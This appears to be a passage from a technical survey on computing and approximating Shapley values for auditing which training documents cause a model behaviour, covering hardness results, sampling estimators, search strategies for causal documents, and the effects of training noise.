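On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It means that no circuit made of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Anthropic's proof shows that at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ steps are necessary. This bound grows faster than any polynomial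 but much more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ steps of the best known method.

Computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is #P-complete (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*). A fast method for such permanents would give a fast method for the Shapley values of weighted majority games, and vice versa. The new theorem rules out one route to both, using only addition and multiplication. A computer can also compare numbers and manipulate individual bits, and a method that does so might still work for zeros and ones. The new proofs do not settle P ≠ NP, because the known implication runs only from a form of P ≠ NP to VP ≠ VNP (Naru News, 2026, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*).

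A proof that P equals NP might not help auditors in practice. Basu and Sabin note that such a proof need not provide a method fast enough to use. It also would not change the query bound, so an auditor who could only submit coalitions and read their scores would still need $2^n-1$ queries to compute an exact value.

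## Which approximations are possible, and which are provably out of reach?

Exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for many kinds of utility function, but an auditor can often accept an estimate. Random sampling can estimate any player's value to within a fixed additive error, and the number of samples does not depend on the number of players. Guaranteeing a small multiplicative error is much harder, and for some utility functions no efficient method can do it. Most values in a large training set are small, so a fixed additive error can be larger than the value an auditor is trying to estimate.

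### What sampling guarantees

The Shapley value of a player $i$ is an average over all orders of the players, so an auditor can estimate it by random sampling. For each sample, the auditor picks an order at random, queries the coalition of players who come before $i$, queries it again with $i$ added, and records the difference. The estimate is the mean of $m$ such differences.

Suppose every marginal contribution lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of bounded random numbers, then implies that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

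$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) derived this bound in *Approximating power indices* for games in which every coalition has utility 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, it comes to 738 samples, or 1,476 queries. The number of players does not appear in the formula, so estimating the value of one document among a million takes no more samples than one among a hundred.

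The number of samples needed does depend on the range of the contributions. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) gives the general bound, which multiplies the number of samples by $r^2$ for contributions that span a range of $r$. If adding a document can remove a behaviour as well as produce it, contributions run from −1 to 1, and the auditor needs four times as many samples as for a range of 1.

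Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so it usually prescribes more samples than needed. Bachrach and colleagues tested it on simulated weighted votes with 10 to 13 players, where they could compute the exact values. They set the error limit at 0.025 or 0.05, and the average error for the Shapley value was between 0.004 and 0.009. About a quarter of the prescribed samples were enough to meet the original targets.

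Estimating every player's value takes more work. One order contains a marginal contribution for each player, but computing them all generally takes a query at every step, or a million trainings per order for a million documents. Newer estimators use each query for all players at once. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that a number of queries proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ keeps the Euclidean error of the whole list of values below $\varepsilon$.

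### The hidden coalition

A multiplicative guarantee requires an exact answer when the true value is zero. Musco and Witter (2024) show in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* why this is infeasible in general. They compare a utility function that is 0 for every coalition with one that is 0 for every coalition except a single hidden one, $H$, for which it is 1.

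All Shapley values are zero under the first function, while the members of $H$ have positive values under the second. The method must therefore determine whether $H$ exists. If $v$ is a black box, it can only search through the $2^n$ coalitions. A description of $v$ does not help in general, because $v$ may be a circuit of logic gates, and deciding whether any input makes such a circuit output 1 is NP-complete.

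But a coalition this hard to find has almost no effect on anyone's Shapley value. If $H$ has $s$ members, the subset formula gives each of them

$$\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{s\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of size $s$ that could be $H$. The larger it is, the smaller the values of $H$'s members. If $H$ consists of 50 documents out of 100, each document in $H$ has a value of about $2 \times 10^{-31}$. An algorithm that returns zero for them makes an additive error far too small to matter in an audit.

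The example is also artificial because, unless $H$ is the full training set, the deployed model does not show the behaviour and there is nothing to investigate. Weighted voting games don't have this weakness, since the full set of players wins and adding players never turns a win into a loss. Chan, Kuang and Xue (2024), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, point out that approximating the values in such a game within any constant factor is NP-hard, because it is hard even to tell whether a player's value is zero. A player who matters to only one coalition can again have an exponentially small value in these games.

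### Limits on any method that uses queries

Bachrach and colleagues proved that no method, sampling or otherwise, can reach exponentially small additive errors with a polynomial number of queries. Their bounds are on the number of queries rather than computing time, so they hold even if P = NP.

Consider a document D and $n$ others, where $n$ is even. Suppose a training set with more than $n/2$ of the other documents always produces the behaviour, and one with fewer never does. D can then make a difference only to coalitions of exactly $n/2$ others. (In the published construction D affects larger coalitions too, which would give it away. Letting every larger coalition show the behaviour regardless avoids the problem.)

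A deterministic method makes no random choices, so we can predict its queries. Unless it queries about half of the coalitions of $n/2$ others, we can choose a utility function under which D makes no difference to any coalition it queries but completes the behaviour in half of all coalitions of that size. The method cannot distinguish this function, which gives D a Banzhaf value proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, from one under which D never matters and has a value of zero. Any deterministic method that guarantees an error below a small constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore needs exponentially many queries, whereas random sampling needs only a number proportional to $n$.

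Randomized algorithms have limits too. If D completes the behaviour in a randomly scattered fraction $f$ of these coalitions, each query finds one with probability at most $f$, so detecting D's influence takes about $1/f$ queries, which is exponentially many when $f$ is exponentially small.

Bachrach and colleagues prove these bounds only for the Banzhaf value, but their construction also works for the Shapley value, with different numbers. Coalitions of $n/2$ others have a total weight of $1/(n+1)$, so D's Shapley value is $\phi = f/(n+1)$ and detecting it takes roughly $1/(n\phi)$ queries. For a value of one in a million among a million documents, that is about one query. The construction therefore shows that exponentially small values are infeasible to detect, but not why values near $1/n$ are hard to estimate.

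### Simple formulas and close comparisons

Multiplicative approximation can fail even for simple utility functions. Arenas and colleagues proved this for classifiers in monotone disjunctive normal form (DNF), which join features into groups with "and", then join the groups with "or", and never use "not". The coded-instructions example has this form, since its behaviour requires "(A and B) or (A and C)".

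Even if each group contains at most two features, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can approximate SHAP scores within any fixed relative error below 100%, unless NP = RP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly. Counting the inputs that a DNF formula accepts is also #P-hard, but it has an FPRAS, so approximating the scores can be harder than approximating the count.

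The proof turns each node of a graph into a feature and uses a formula that is true when the selected nodes include two with no edge between them. The formula is false exactly when every two selected nodes share an edge, which means they form a clique. The proof then joins a new feature $x$ to this formula with "or". Since $x$ changes the output only when the original formula is false, its SHAP score is a weighted count of cliques.

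Replacing each node with many connected copies makes a large clique contribute exponentially more to this count than a small one. We could then use even a rough multiplicative estimate of the score to tell a graph that has a clique of $m$ nodes from one whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ nodes, which is NP-hard. The scores in this proof are exponentially small, as they are with the hidden coalition.

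Even if an auditor only wants to know which of two features has the higher SHAP score, the problem can be hard. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can reliably decide this for monotone DNF formulas with up to three features in each term.

Sampling can still settle the comparison when the gap is large enough. Bachrach and colleagues rank $n$ players by computing a confidence interval for each, with an error probability of $\delta/n$ per interval. If no two intervals overlap, the whole ranking is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. The hard comparisons must therefore include near-ties, whose gaps are too small to resolve with any polynomial number of samples. An auditor can report such a pair as tied, unless a rule attaches consequences to the exact order.

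### When relative error is achievable

These results for DNF formulas do not carry over directly to training data, because a SHAP score replaces absent features with random values, while a data audit removes absent documents. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the training set contains both documents from at least one of several pairs, and no single document is enough. If one document in a pair comes first in the order and its partner comes second, adding the partner produces the behaviour. This has probability $1/(n(n-1))$, so the partner's Shapley value is at least that large. In the coded-instructions example, B's value of 1/6 equals this minimum.

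In *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024) use the term "gap property" for cases where every Shapley value is either zero or at least one over a polynomial. They describe a large class of database queries that have this property, with the facts in the database as players. Limiting the additive error to a small fraction of the smallest possible nonzero value then also limits the multiplicative error. Documents that never change the result get an estimate of exactly zero, because all their samples are zero. The same kind of formula that makes SHAP scores hard to approximate can therefore allow an FPRAS when absent players are removed from the input.

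*Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, 2012) gives an efficient multiplicative approximation for another class of games, in which adding a player never lowers the utility and a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. In a game with $n$ players, each player then contributes most when it arrives last, which happens in $1/n$ of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is at least $1/n$ of its largest contribution. As Chan and colleagues explain, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to the ratio between the largest contribution and the average one, which here is at most $n$.

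The argument also works for diminishing returns, where a member's contribution only shrinks as the coalition grows, because the contribution is then largest when the member joins first. Training data can mix the two patterns. In the coded-instructions example, B adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to {A}, and 0 to {A, C}, so its contribution grows and then shrinks.

A polynomial number of samples can still be too many. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) gives an FPRAS for dividing the savings when players build a shared network instead of connecting separately. For a basic version of the game with 22 players, a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, its formula requires about 17 billion samples. Computing the exact answer by querying every coalition would take 4.2 million queries.

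Some negative results have little bearing on audits because they rely on a utility that is itself hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a measure of responsibility for database answers that has no FPRAS under a standard assumption. The proof uses efficiency, the property that the shares add up to the total. Close estimates of all the shares would therefore give a close estimate of the total, which is NP-hard to approximate in this case. An auditor doesn't face this obstacle, since testing the deployed model gives the total, $v(N)$.

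### A million documents

For training data, values near $1/n$ are a more practical problem than exponentially small ones. Suppose a million documents contribute equally to a behaviour, so that each has a Shapley value of $10^{-6}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 10^{-12}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{12}$$

samples for a single document. Each sample takes two trainings, and the estimate could still be off by the document's entire value.

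This figure is so large partly because the inequality uses only the range of the contributions. Their variance can be much smaller. If the behaviour is either present or absent and more data never removes it, each sample is 1 with probability $10^{-6}$ and 0 otherwise, so the variance $\sigma^2$ is also about $10^{-6}$. To get within half of the value with 95% probability, we set $\varepsilon = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ and use the normal approximation:

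$$\frac{1.96^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 1.5 \times 10^7.$$

Maleki and colleagues warn that the normal approximation guarantees nothing for a finite number of samples. They use Chebyshev's inequality instead, which gives $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, or 80 million samples. In this case we can check the normal approximation's figure of 15.4 million directly. On average, about 15 of those samples will be ones, and the estimate is within 50% of the true value if the count is between 8 and 23, which happens about 96% of the time.

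The smaller sample count assumes that nearly all samples are zero. Suppose chance differences between training runs make one sample in ten equal to 1 or −1, each equally often. The variance then rises to about 0.1, and the same formula gives $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ samples.

All these figures are sufficient for one simple method, but they are not lower bounds. If the auditor knows that the documents are interchangeable, symmetry gives their values without sampling. Without such knowledge, the savings from a better method are limited. Suppose the behaviour never appears without a certain document, and adding that document produces it in one coalition out of a million, scattered at random. The document's value is then about $10^{-6}$, and any method needs on the order of a million queries to have a good chance of detecting its effect. This is far below the Hoeffding figure but only about 15 times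 smaller than the variance-based one.

Tens of millions of evaluations may be feasible when the players are model components, since each evaluation is a forward pass, but when the players are documents, each would require a training run.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

If a behaviour needs all of $t$ particular documents and nothing else, each of them has a Shapley value of $1/t$ by symmetry, and all other documents have a value of zero. An auditor can find one of the $t$ documents without estimating any values. The auditor puts all $n$ documents in some order and looks for the last of the $t$. If a model trained on the first half shows the behaviour, that document is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Each further training run, on a longer or shorter initial stretch, halves the remaining candidates, so about $\log_2 n$ runs identify the document, or about 20 for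 a million documents.

An auditor can find the others by moving the documents already found to the front of the order and searching again. Finding ten necessary documents this way takes about 200 training runs. Measuring every leave-one-out effect would also identify them, but it would take a million and one training runs.

The search works for any yes-or-no behaviour that more data never removes. If documents are added in random order, the probability that the search returns a given document equals that document's Shapley value, because the search finds the document whose addition produces the behaviour. A document with a value of 0.1 therefore turns up about once in ten searches, and one with a value of $10^{-6}$ about once in a million. In 50 searches, or 1,000 trainings, a document with a value of at least 0.1 has about a 97% chance of appearing at least twice. If no document repeats,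 the auditor has good evidence that no single document has a value that large.

| Cause, among a million documents | Shapley values | Trainings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten documents, all necessary | 0.1 each | About 200 to find all ten |
| One document, plus any half of the rest | 0.5 for the one, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for each of the rest | About 200 to see the one document repeatedly |
| One document, plus any of 100 interchangeable keys | 0.99 for the one, 0.0001 for each key | About 20 for the one, then 20 per key |
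| Any half of the documents | $10^{-6}$ each | About 30 million to estimate one value within half |

The second case is closer to how a language model learns. A model trained on ten documents can do very little, so even a behaviour with a specific trigger usually also needs a large amount of ordinary text. The ordinary text gets half of the credit, but that half is spread across so many documents that none is likely to appear twice in a few searches. The specific document appears in about half of the searches.

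Finding interchangeable keys takes much less work than measuring their Shapley values. A search in random order returns a key only about once in 101 attempts, and each particular key about once in 10,100. If the auditor instead puts the main document first, every search ends at a key. The auditor can then find all 100 keys in about 2,000 training runs by removing each key found and searching again.

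These searches are sensitive to noise, because one wrong answer sends the rest of the search to the wrong part of the order. If each training run gives a misleading result 10% of the time, all 20 steps are correct in only 12% of searches. Repeating every step seven times and taking the majority result raises this to about 95%, but takes 140 training runs. A behaviour that varies by degree also needs a yes-or-no threshold, and the result can depend on where the auditor sets it.

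Finding a cause takes few training runs when a few documents hold a large share of the credit, or when finding a few documents makes the others easy to isolate. The size of the training set then adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of runs. Measuring individual contributions takes many runs when the credit is spread across a large part of the data. A search still returns a document every time in that case, but naming it as the cause would be misleading, since a different order would probably have produced another document.

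An auditor can avoid tiny values by grouping players together, for example by treating each data supplier as one player. Grouping changes what the values measure as well as how much computation they need. In the coded-instructions example, B and C have a combined value of 1/3 as separate players, but if one supplier owns both and counts as a single player, that supplier's value is 1/2.

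## How do sampling methods estimate Shapley values, and how many trainings do they need?

Sampling methods estimate Shapley values from a small fraction of the coalitions. They differ in which coalitions they query and in how many players' estimates each query improves. For 1,000 documents and a modest error limit, the proven bounds range from about 14 million to 2 billion trainings. These are worst-case figures, and an audit may need far fewer. However, much of that reduction disappears when random differences between training runs are larger than a document's effect.

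### One order at a time

The simplest method, permutation sampling, averages marginal contributions over random orders, as in the previous section. Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada proposed it in 2009. The auditor queries the coalition after each player joins, so each order takes $n$ queries and gives one sample for every player. The contributions within an order add up to $v(N)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders the auditor samples.

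Jia and colleagues measure the error of the whole list of values by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. To keep this below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have every single value within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. For utilities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$\frac{2n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 documents, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2.1 million orders, or 2.1 billion trainings. If the model can learn from one document at a time without starting again, each order takes only one training run.

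*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced a shortcut called truncated Monte Carlo. An extra document usually changes the score less as the training set grows, so the algorithm stops partway through an order, once the score is close enough to the full model's, and records a contribution of zero for every remaining document. Stopping early skips the trainings that use the most data.

If a behaviour is either present or absent and more data never removes it, truncation causes no error, because every contribution after the behaviour appears is zero. If the score changes gradually, truncation can cause an error that more sampling does not remove. For example, if one late document would raise the score and another would lower it by the same amount, the algorithm records zero for both.

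### Sharing each query

Permutation sampling uses each query for at most two players. Jia and colleagues designed a method called group testing, in which a single query can help estimate every player's value. The auditor picks a coalition size $k$ from 1 to $n-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$, then queries a random coalition $S$ of that size. For any two players $i$ and $j$, the auditor records $v(S)$ if $S$ contains only $i$, $-v(S)$ if it contains only $j$, and zero otherwise. The average of these records, multiplied by $Z = 2(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1))$, estimates $\phi_i - \phi_j$. Since the values add up to $v(N)$, the differences are enough to recover them all.

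In the earlier example with coded instructions, $Z$ is 3. Of the coalitions that group testing can draw, only {A, B} and {A, C} have utility 1. Only {A, C} affects the comparison of A with B, because {A, B} contains both. It comes up in one query out of six, so the estimate averages $3 \times 1/6 = 1/2$, which equals the true difference between the Shapley values of A and B, $2/3 - 1/6$.

The number of queries grows as $n(\log n)^2$, compared with $n^2 \log n$ for permutation sampling. The original bound still requires about 1.4 billion queries for the 1,000 documents because its constants are large. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) tightens the analysis and improves the algorithm by adding a dummy player. The dummy never changes the utility, so its value is zero. The auditor then needs only the $n$ differences between each player's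 value and the dummy's, instead of one for every pair of players. The rate of growth stays the same, but the number of queries for 1,000 documents falls to about 60 million.

Wang and Jia also point out that most queries provide no information about a given pair of players, because the coalition contains both or neither. The share of queries that do is $2/Z$, which is about 13% for 1,000 players and 7% for a million. They report that several studies, including their own, found no clear practical advantage for the method over permutation sampling.

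Permutation sampling works well because it measures marginal contributions directly. Suppose utilities vary between coalitions with a standard deviation of 0.05, while a document's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of only 0.001. A method that compares whole utilities must average out a spread 50 times as large, which takes about 2,500 times as many samples per player. Using each query for all $n$ players reduces the total by a factor of roughly $n$, so in this case the method needs fewer queries than permutation sampling only with several thousand players.

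Stratified sampling reduces the spread by estimating a player's mean marginal contribution separately for each coalition size and averaging over the sizes. Differences between sizes then no longer add to the spread, and the auditor can take more samples at the sizes where contributions vary most. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) traces this approach from Maleki and colleagues to later work by Castro and others on how best to allocate the samples.

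*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) combines stratification with shared queries. It splits a player's value into the average utility of coalitions with the player minus the average utility of those without the player. One random coalition improves the estimated "with" average for all its members, and another improves the estimated "without" average for everyone it leaves out. The method stratifies coalitions by size, which helps because coalitions of the same size tend to have similar utilities. After $T$ queries, with $T$ much larger than $n \log n$, each estimate's variance is at most proportional to $\log n/T$, compared with $n/T$ for permutation sampling.

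### Shapley values as a regression

Shapley values also solve a fitting problem. Give each player a number $x_i$ so that the numbers of a coalition's members add up as nearly as possible to its utility. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{S \ne \emptyset, N} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Big( \sum_{i \in S} x_i - v(S) \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = v(N).$$

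Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights in this sum and fits the numbers to the sampled utilities. It draws coalition sizes from the same distribution as group testing. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Ian Covert and Su-In Lee could prove only that its estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows. They built a version that is also provably unbiased, but in their test on census data its variance was much higher, while the original showed almost no bias.

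Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes the sampling distribution. It picks a coalition size uniformly from 1 to $n-1$, then a random coalition of that size. Each coalition's probability is therefore proportional to its leverage score, a standard measure of how much one observation can affect a regression. In their tests, with input features as players, the error was about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in a widely used software library.

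For a fixed failure probability, Leverage SHAP needs a number of queries proportional to $n \log n + n/\varepsilon$ to guarantee that the weighted sum of squares above is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times its minimum. This does not guarantee that any individual player's estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of its exact Shapley value.

In the coded-instructions example, the minimum is 1/9, because no fixed numbers for A, B and C can fit all the coalitions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee allows an estimate between 0.018 and 0.316 for B, whose true value is 0.167. In general, a minimum of $R$ allows a squared Euclidean error as large as $\varepsilon n R$. The guarantee is strong when $v$ is nearly a sum of separate effects and weaker when players act mainly in combination.

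### Two methods from 2026

Adalina, the method by Li and colleagues, needs at most about

$$\frac{4\pi^2 n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

queries to keep the Euclidean error below $\varepsilon$, for utilities between −1 and 1. For the 1,000 documents, this comes to about 14 million. Earlier proofs bounded each player's error separately and added up the probabilities of failure, which introduced a factor of $\log n$. Li and colleagues avoid this by bounding the list of errors as a single vector.

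The basic algorithm draws a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$ and queries a random coalition of that size. It adds a multiple of that coalition's utility to the running total of each member and subtracts another multiple from the total of every other player. It stores one number per player. An earlier method with a similar query bound stores a number of values proportional to $n^2$, or about a trillion for a million documents.

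Adalina also adapts to the utility function by fitting a function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracting it from $v$. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged but reduces the spread of the samples. One such function depends only on the coalition's size and is zero for the empty and full coalitions. Its Shapley values are all zero because symmetry makes them equal and efficiency makes them sum to zero.

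Li and colleagues also explain when paired sampling, the common practice of querying each coalition together with its complement, helps. It reduces the error if the product of their utilities is positive on average. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, pairing therefore helps if the training data sometimes splits into two parts that both produce it.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that many existing estimators have the same leading error term. Each one relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a simpler function $h$ that approximates $v$. Shapley values are additive, so $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(h) + \phi_i(v-h)$. If the Shapley values of $h$ are easy to compute exactly, only the remainder $v-h$ needs sampling. When the weighted remainder has a tenth of the original spread, the same precision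 takes about a hundredth of the queries.

Their estimator, EASE, uses an initial set of queries to fit $h$ and decide which coalitions to sample next, then uses new queries to estimate the remainder. In their experiments, it had a lower mean squared error than existing methods with the same number of queries. The formula for the leading error becomes accurate once the number of queries exceeds $n$ by a power of $\log n$. It predicts the average error for one player or for the sum over a group of players, but it doesn't give a fixed limit for every utility function.

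### What the bounds limit

The last column below uses $n = 1{,}000$ and, where $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean error, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Method | Growth in queries | What the result covers | Queries for 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ | Euclidean error of the list | 2.1 billion |
| Group testing, revised | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ | Euclidean error of the list | 60 million |
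| Adalina | $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ | Euclidean error of the list | 14 million |
| Stratified, shared queries | Any budget well above $n\log n$ | Variance of each value | No fixed $\varepsilon$ |
| Leverage SHAP | $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ | Regression objective | A different $\varepsilon$ |
| EASE | Above $n$ by a power of $\log n$ | Leading mean squared error | No fixed $\varepsilon$ |

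A Euclidean error of 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 documents is about 0.003 per document. If the values add up to 1, that is three times the average value. The whole error could also fall on one document. To reduce the typical error to the average value of $1/n$, the auditor must set $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$, and Adalina's bound on the number of trainings then grows as $n^2$. For a million documents, the bound is about $10^{14}$ trainings.

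Whole data sources can have somewhat larger values. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study how a source's value changes as more sources from the same population are added. Its marginal contribution to $k$ others shrinks roughly as $1/k$, so its Shapley value among $n$ sources, which averages over all coalition sizes, shrinks as $\log n/n$. An estimator's relative error therefore approaches zero if its absolute error shrinks faster than $\log n/n$. Their model assumes that utility depends on the mix of data, not its amount, so it leaves out what a language model gains from more text of the same kind.

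### Noise from training

Neural network training uses random starting weights and a random data order, so the auditor has to decide what $v(S)$ means. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023) describes fixing the random choices, which gives values for one particular released model, or averaging the score over all random choices, which gives values for what the training procedure tends to produce.

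Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a training example can drastically change the distribution of outcomes without changing its mean. For instance, a document might make a harmful behaviour much stronger in some runs and weaker in others, an effect that the average can hide.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of leaving out a single training image could be distinguished from training noise. They trained small image classifiers repeatedly, with and without each image, and calculated a p-value for the difference in loss, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if removing the image had no effect. With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the initial weights varied and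 0.025 when only the order of the data varied. With 500 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49, so removing an image usually had no detectable effect. A few pairs of training and test images did show a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only in such cases. *f-INE* (2025) warns that data which seems safe to delete after one training run may matter in the next.

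Suppose accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and adding a document changes average accuracy by 0.001 points. Estimating that marginal contribution with a 95% margin of error equal to its own size would take about 300,000 pairs of trainings. Permutation sampling loses much of its advantage in this case because the differences it averages are mostly noise.

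The worst-case bounds still hold for the average score if every measured score stays within the assumed range and the runs are independent. It is also unnecessary to train several times on each coalition. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the variance between coalitions and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance from training. With $B$ trainings in total and $R$ of them on each coalition, an average over randomly sampled coalitions has variance

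$$\frac{R\,\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_t^2}{B},$$

which is smallest at $R = 1$. The auditor does better to train once on each coalition and sample more coalitions. Repeats make sense when someone needs the utilities of particular subsets, for example to test an attribution method. Averaging five or more runs per subset is common there, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026).

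### Values that give up efficiency

Some researchers respond to the noise by changing the value they estimate. A player's value can be defined as its average marginal contribution to a random coalition that includes each other player independently with probability $t$. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average is the Shapley value. If $t$ is always 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, and if $t$ is always 1, it is the leave-one-out effect. Every such rule satisfies all the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency, and giving up efficiency lets the auditor choose which coalitions count most.

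*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) gives more weight to small coalitions, where a single example has a larger effect relative to the noise. In tests with 200 training points, 10% of them mislabelled, the marginal contributions of good and bad points differed clearly in small coalitions but were indistinguishable in coalitions of more than about 150 points. Beta Shapley draws $t$ from a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 can be adjusted. With one standard setting, the average coalition contains about 6% of the data.

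Watson and colleagues go further and use only coalitions in a narrow range of small to medium sizes, leaving out the smallest because models trained on them are mostly noise. For some simple models, such as regularised logistic regression, they prove that the number of samples needed at coalition size $k$ falls as $1/k^2$. Their values had correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with ordinary Shapley estimates and were up to 9.9 times faster to compute.

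Small coalitions are a poor choice for behaviours that appear only after training on a lot of data. If a language model trained on 6% of its data never shows the behaviour, every document gets a value near zero. The results can also depend on the arbitrary choice of score for coalitions too small to train a proper model. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found that this choice could move the median data point substantially in the Shapley ranking, while Banzhaf rankings were much more stable.

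Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argue for the Banzhaf value because it is the most robust to noise in the utilities. They measure robustness by a safety margin, the smallest change in the utilities that can reverse the order of two players who differ by at least $\tau$, on average, at every coalition size. The size of the change is its Euclidean length over all coalitions. For 20 players, the margin is $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $13\tau$ for the Shapley value and $512\tau$ for the Banzhaf value. No rule that satisfies the three remaining axioms has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

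They also computed values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random training seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the rankings were nearly unrelated. For the Banzhaf value, it was 0.856.

The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. The auditor queries random coalitions, including each player with probability 1/2. A player's estimate is the average utility of the coalitions that include the player minus the average utility of those that don't, so every query contributes to every player's estimate. A number of queries proportional to $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ keeps the error in every player's value below $\varepsilon$. Wang and Jia prove that this difference of averages can't estimate the Shapley value under any sampling distribution.

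A stable ranking is not always more useful. In Wang and Jia's tests of finding wrong labels, the Banzhaf value did better on CIFAR-10, but the Shapley value did better on several other datasets, including one on fraud. The Banzhaf value also depends almost entirely on coalitions of about half the players. With a million documents, nearly all random coalitions contain between 498,000 and 502,000 documents. If a behaviour needs 60% of the data to appear, almost none of these coalitions would show it, and the auditor would estimate every document's value as zero.

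### Sampled values against exact ones

For nearest-neighbour models, researchers can check sampled Shapley values on large datasets. In July 2026, Lyu and Peng used their exact algorithm to test permutation sampling on 17 regression datasets. They gave sampling the same running time as the exact algorithm and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

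With 10 validation points, the median $\tau$ fell from 0.93 at 150 training points to 0.34 at 100,000. A $\tau$ of 0.34 means that sampling puts about a third of all pairs in the wrong order. Averaging over 100 validation points raised the median at 100,000 training points to 0.64. Lyu and Peng also compared separate runs of 3,000 orders each. Two runs disagreed on 11% of the top tenth of the points on the smallest datasets and on 62% on the largest.

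Part of the gap exists because the exact algorithm is so fast. When Lyu and Peng gave sampling the running time of a slower exact method, $\tau$ was 0.94 at 1,000 points and 0.95 at 3,000. But $\tau$ still fell to 0.45 at 100,000 points with a fixed 3,000 orders, so time was not the only cause. A rough ranking was good enough for some purposes. Sampling found deliberately corrupted data as well as the exact values did, and removing the most or least valuable points had similar effects with either ranking.

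None of these numbers carries over directly to neural networks. A nearest-neighbour model has no training noise, and a point matters only when it is among the few nearest to a test point, so most of its sampled contributions are zero. Contributions in a neural network may be spread more evenly, which would make sampling easier, but training noise would make it harder. Sampling also can't be compared with a fast exact algorithm at equal running time, because neural networks have no such algorithm.

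The runs that differed on 62% of the top points used 3,000 orderings of 100,000 points. Retraining a neural network from scratch for each point in each ordering would take 300 million trainings.

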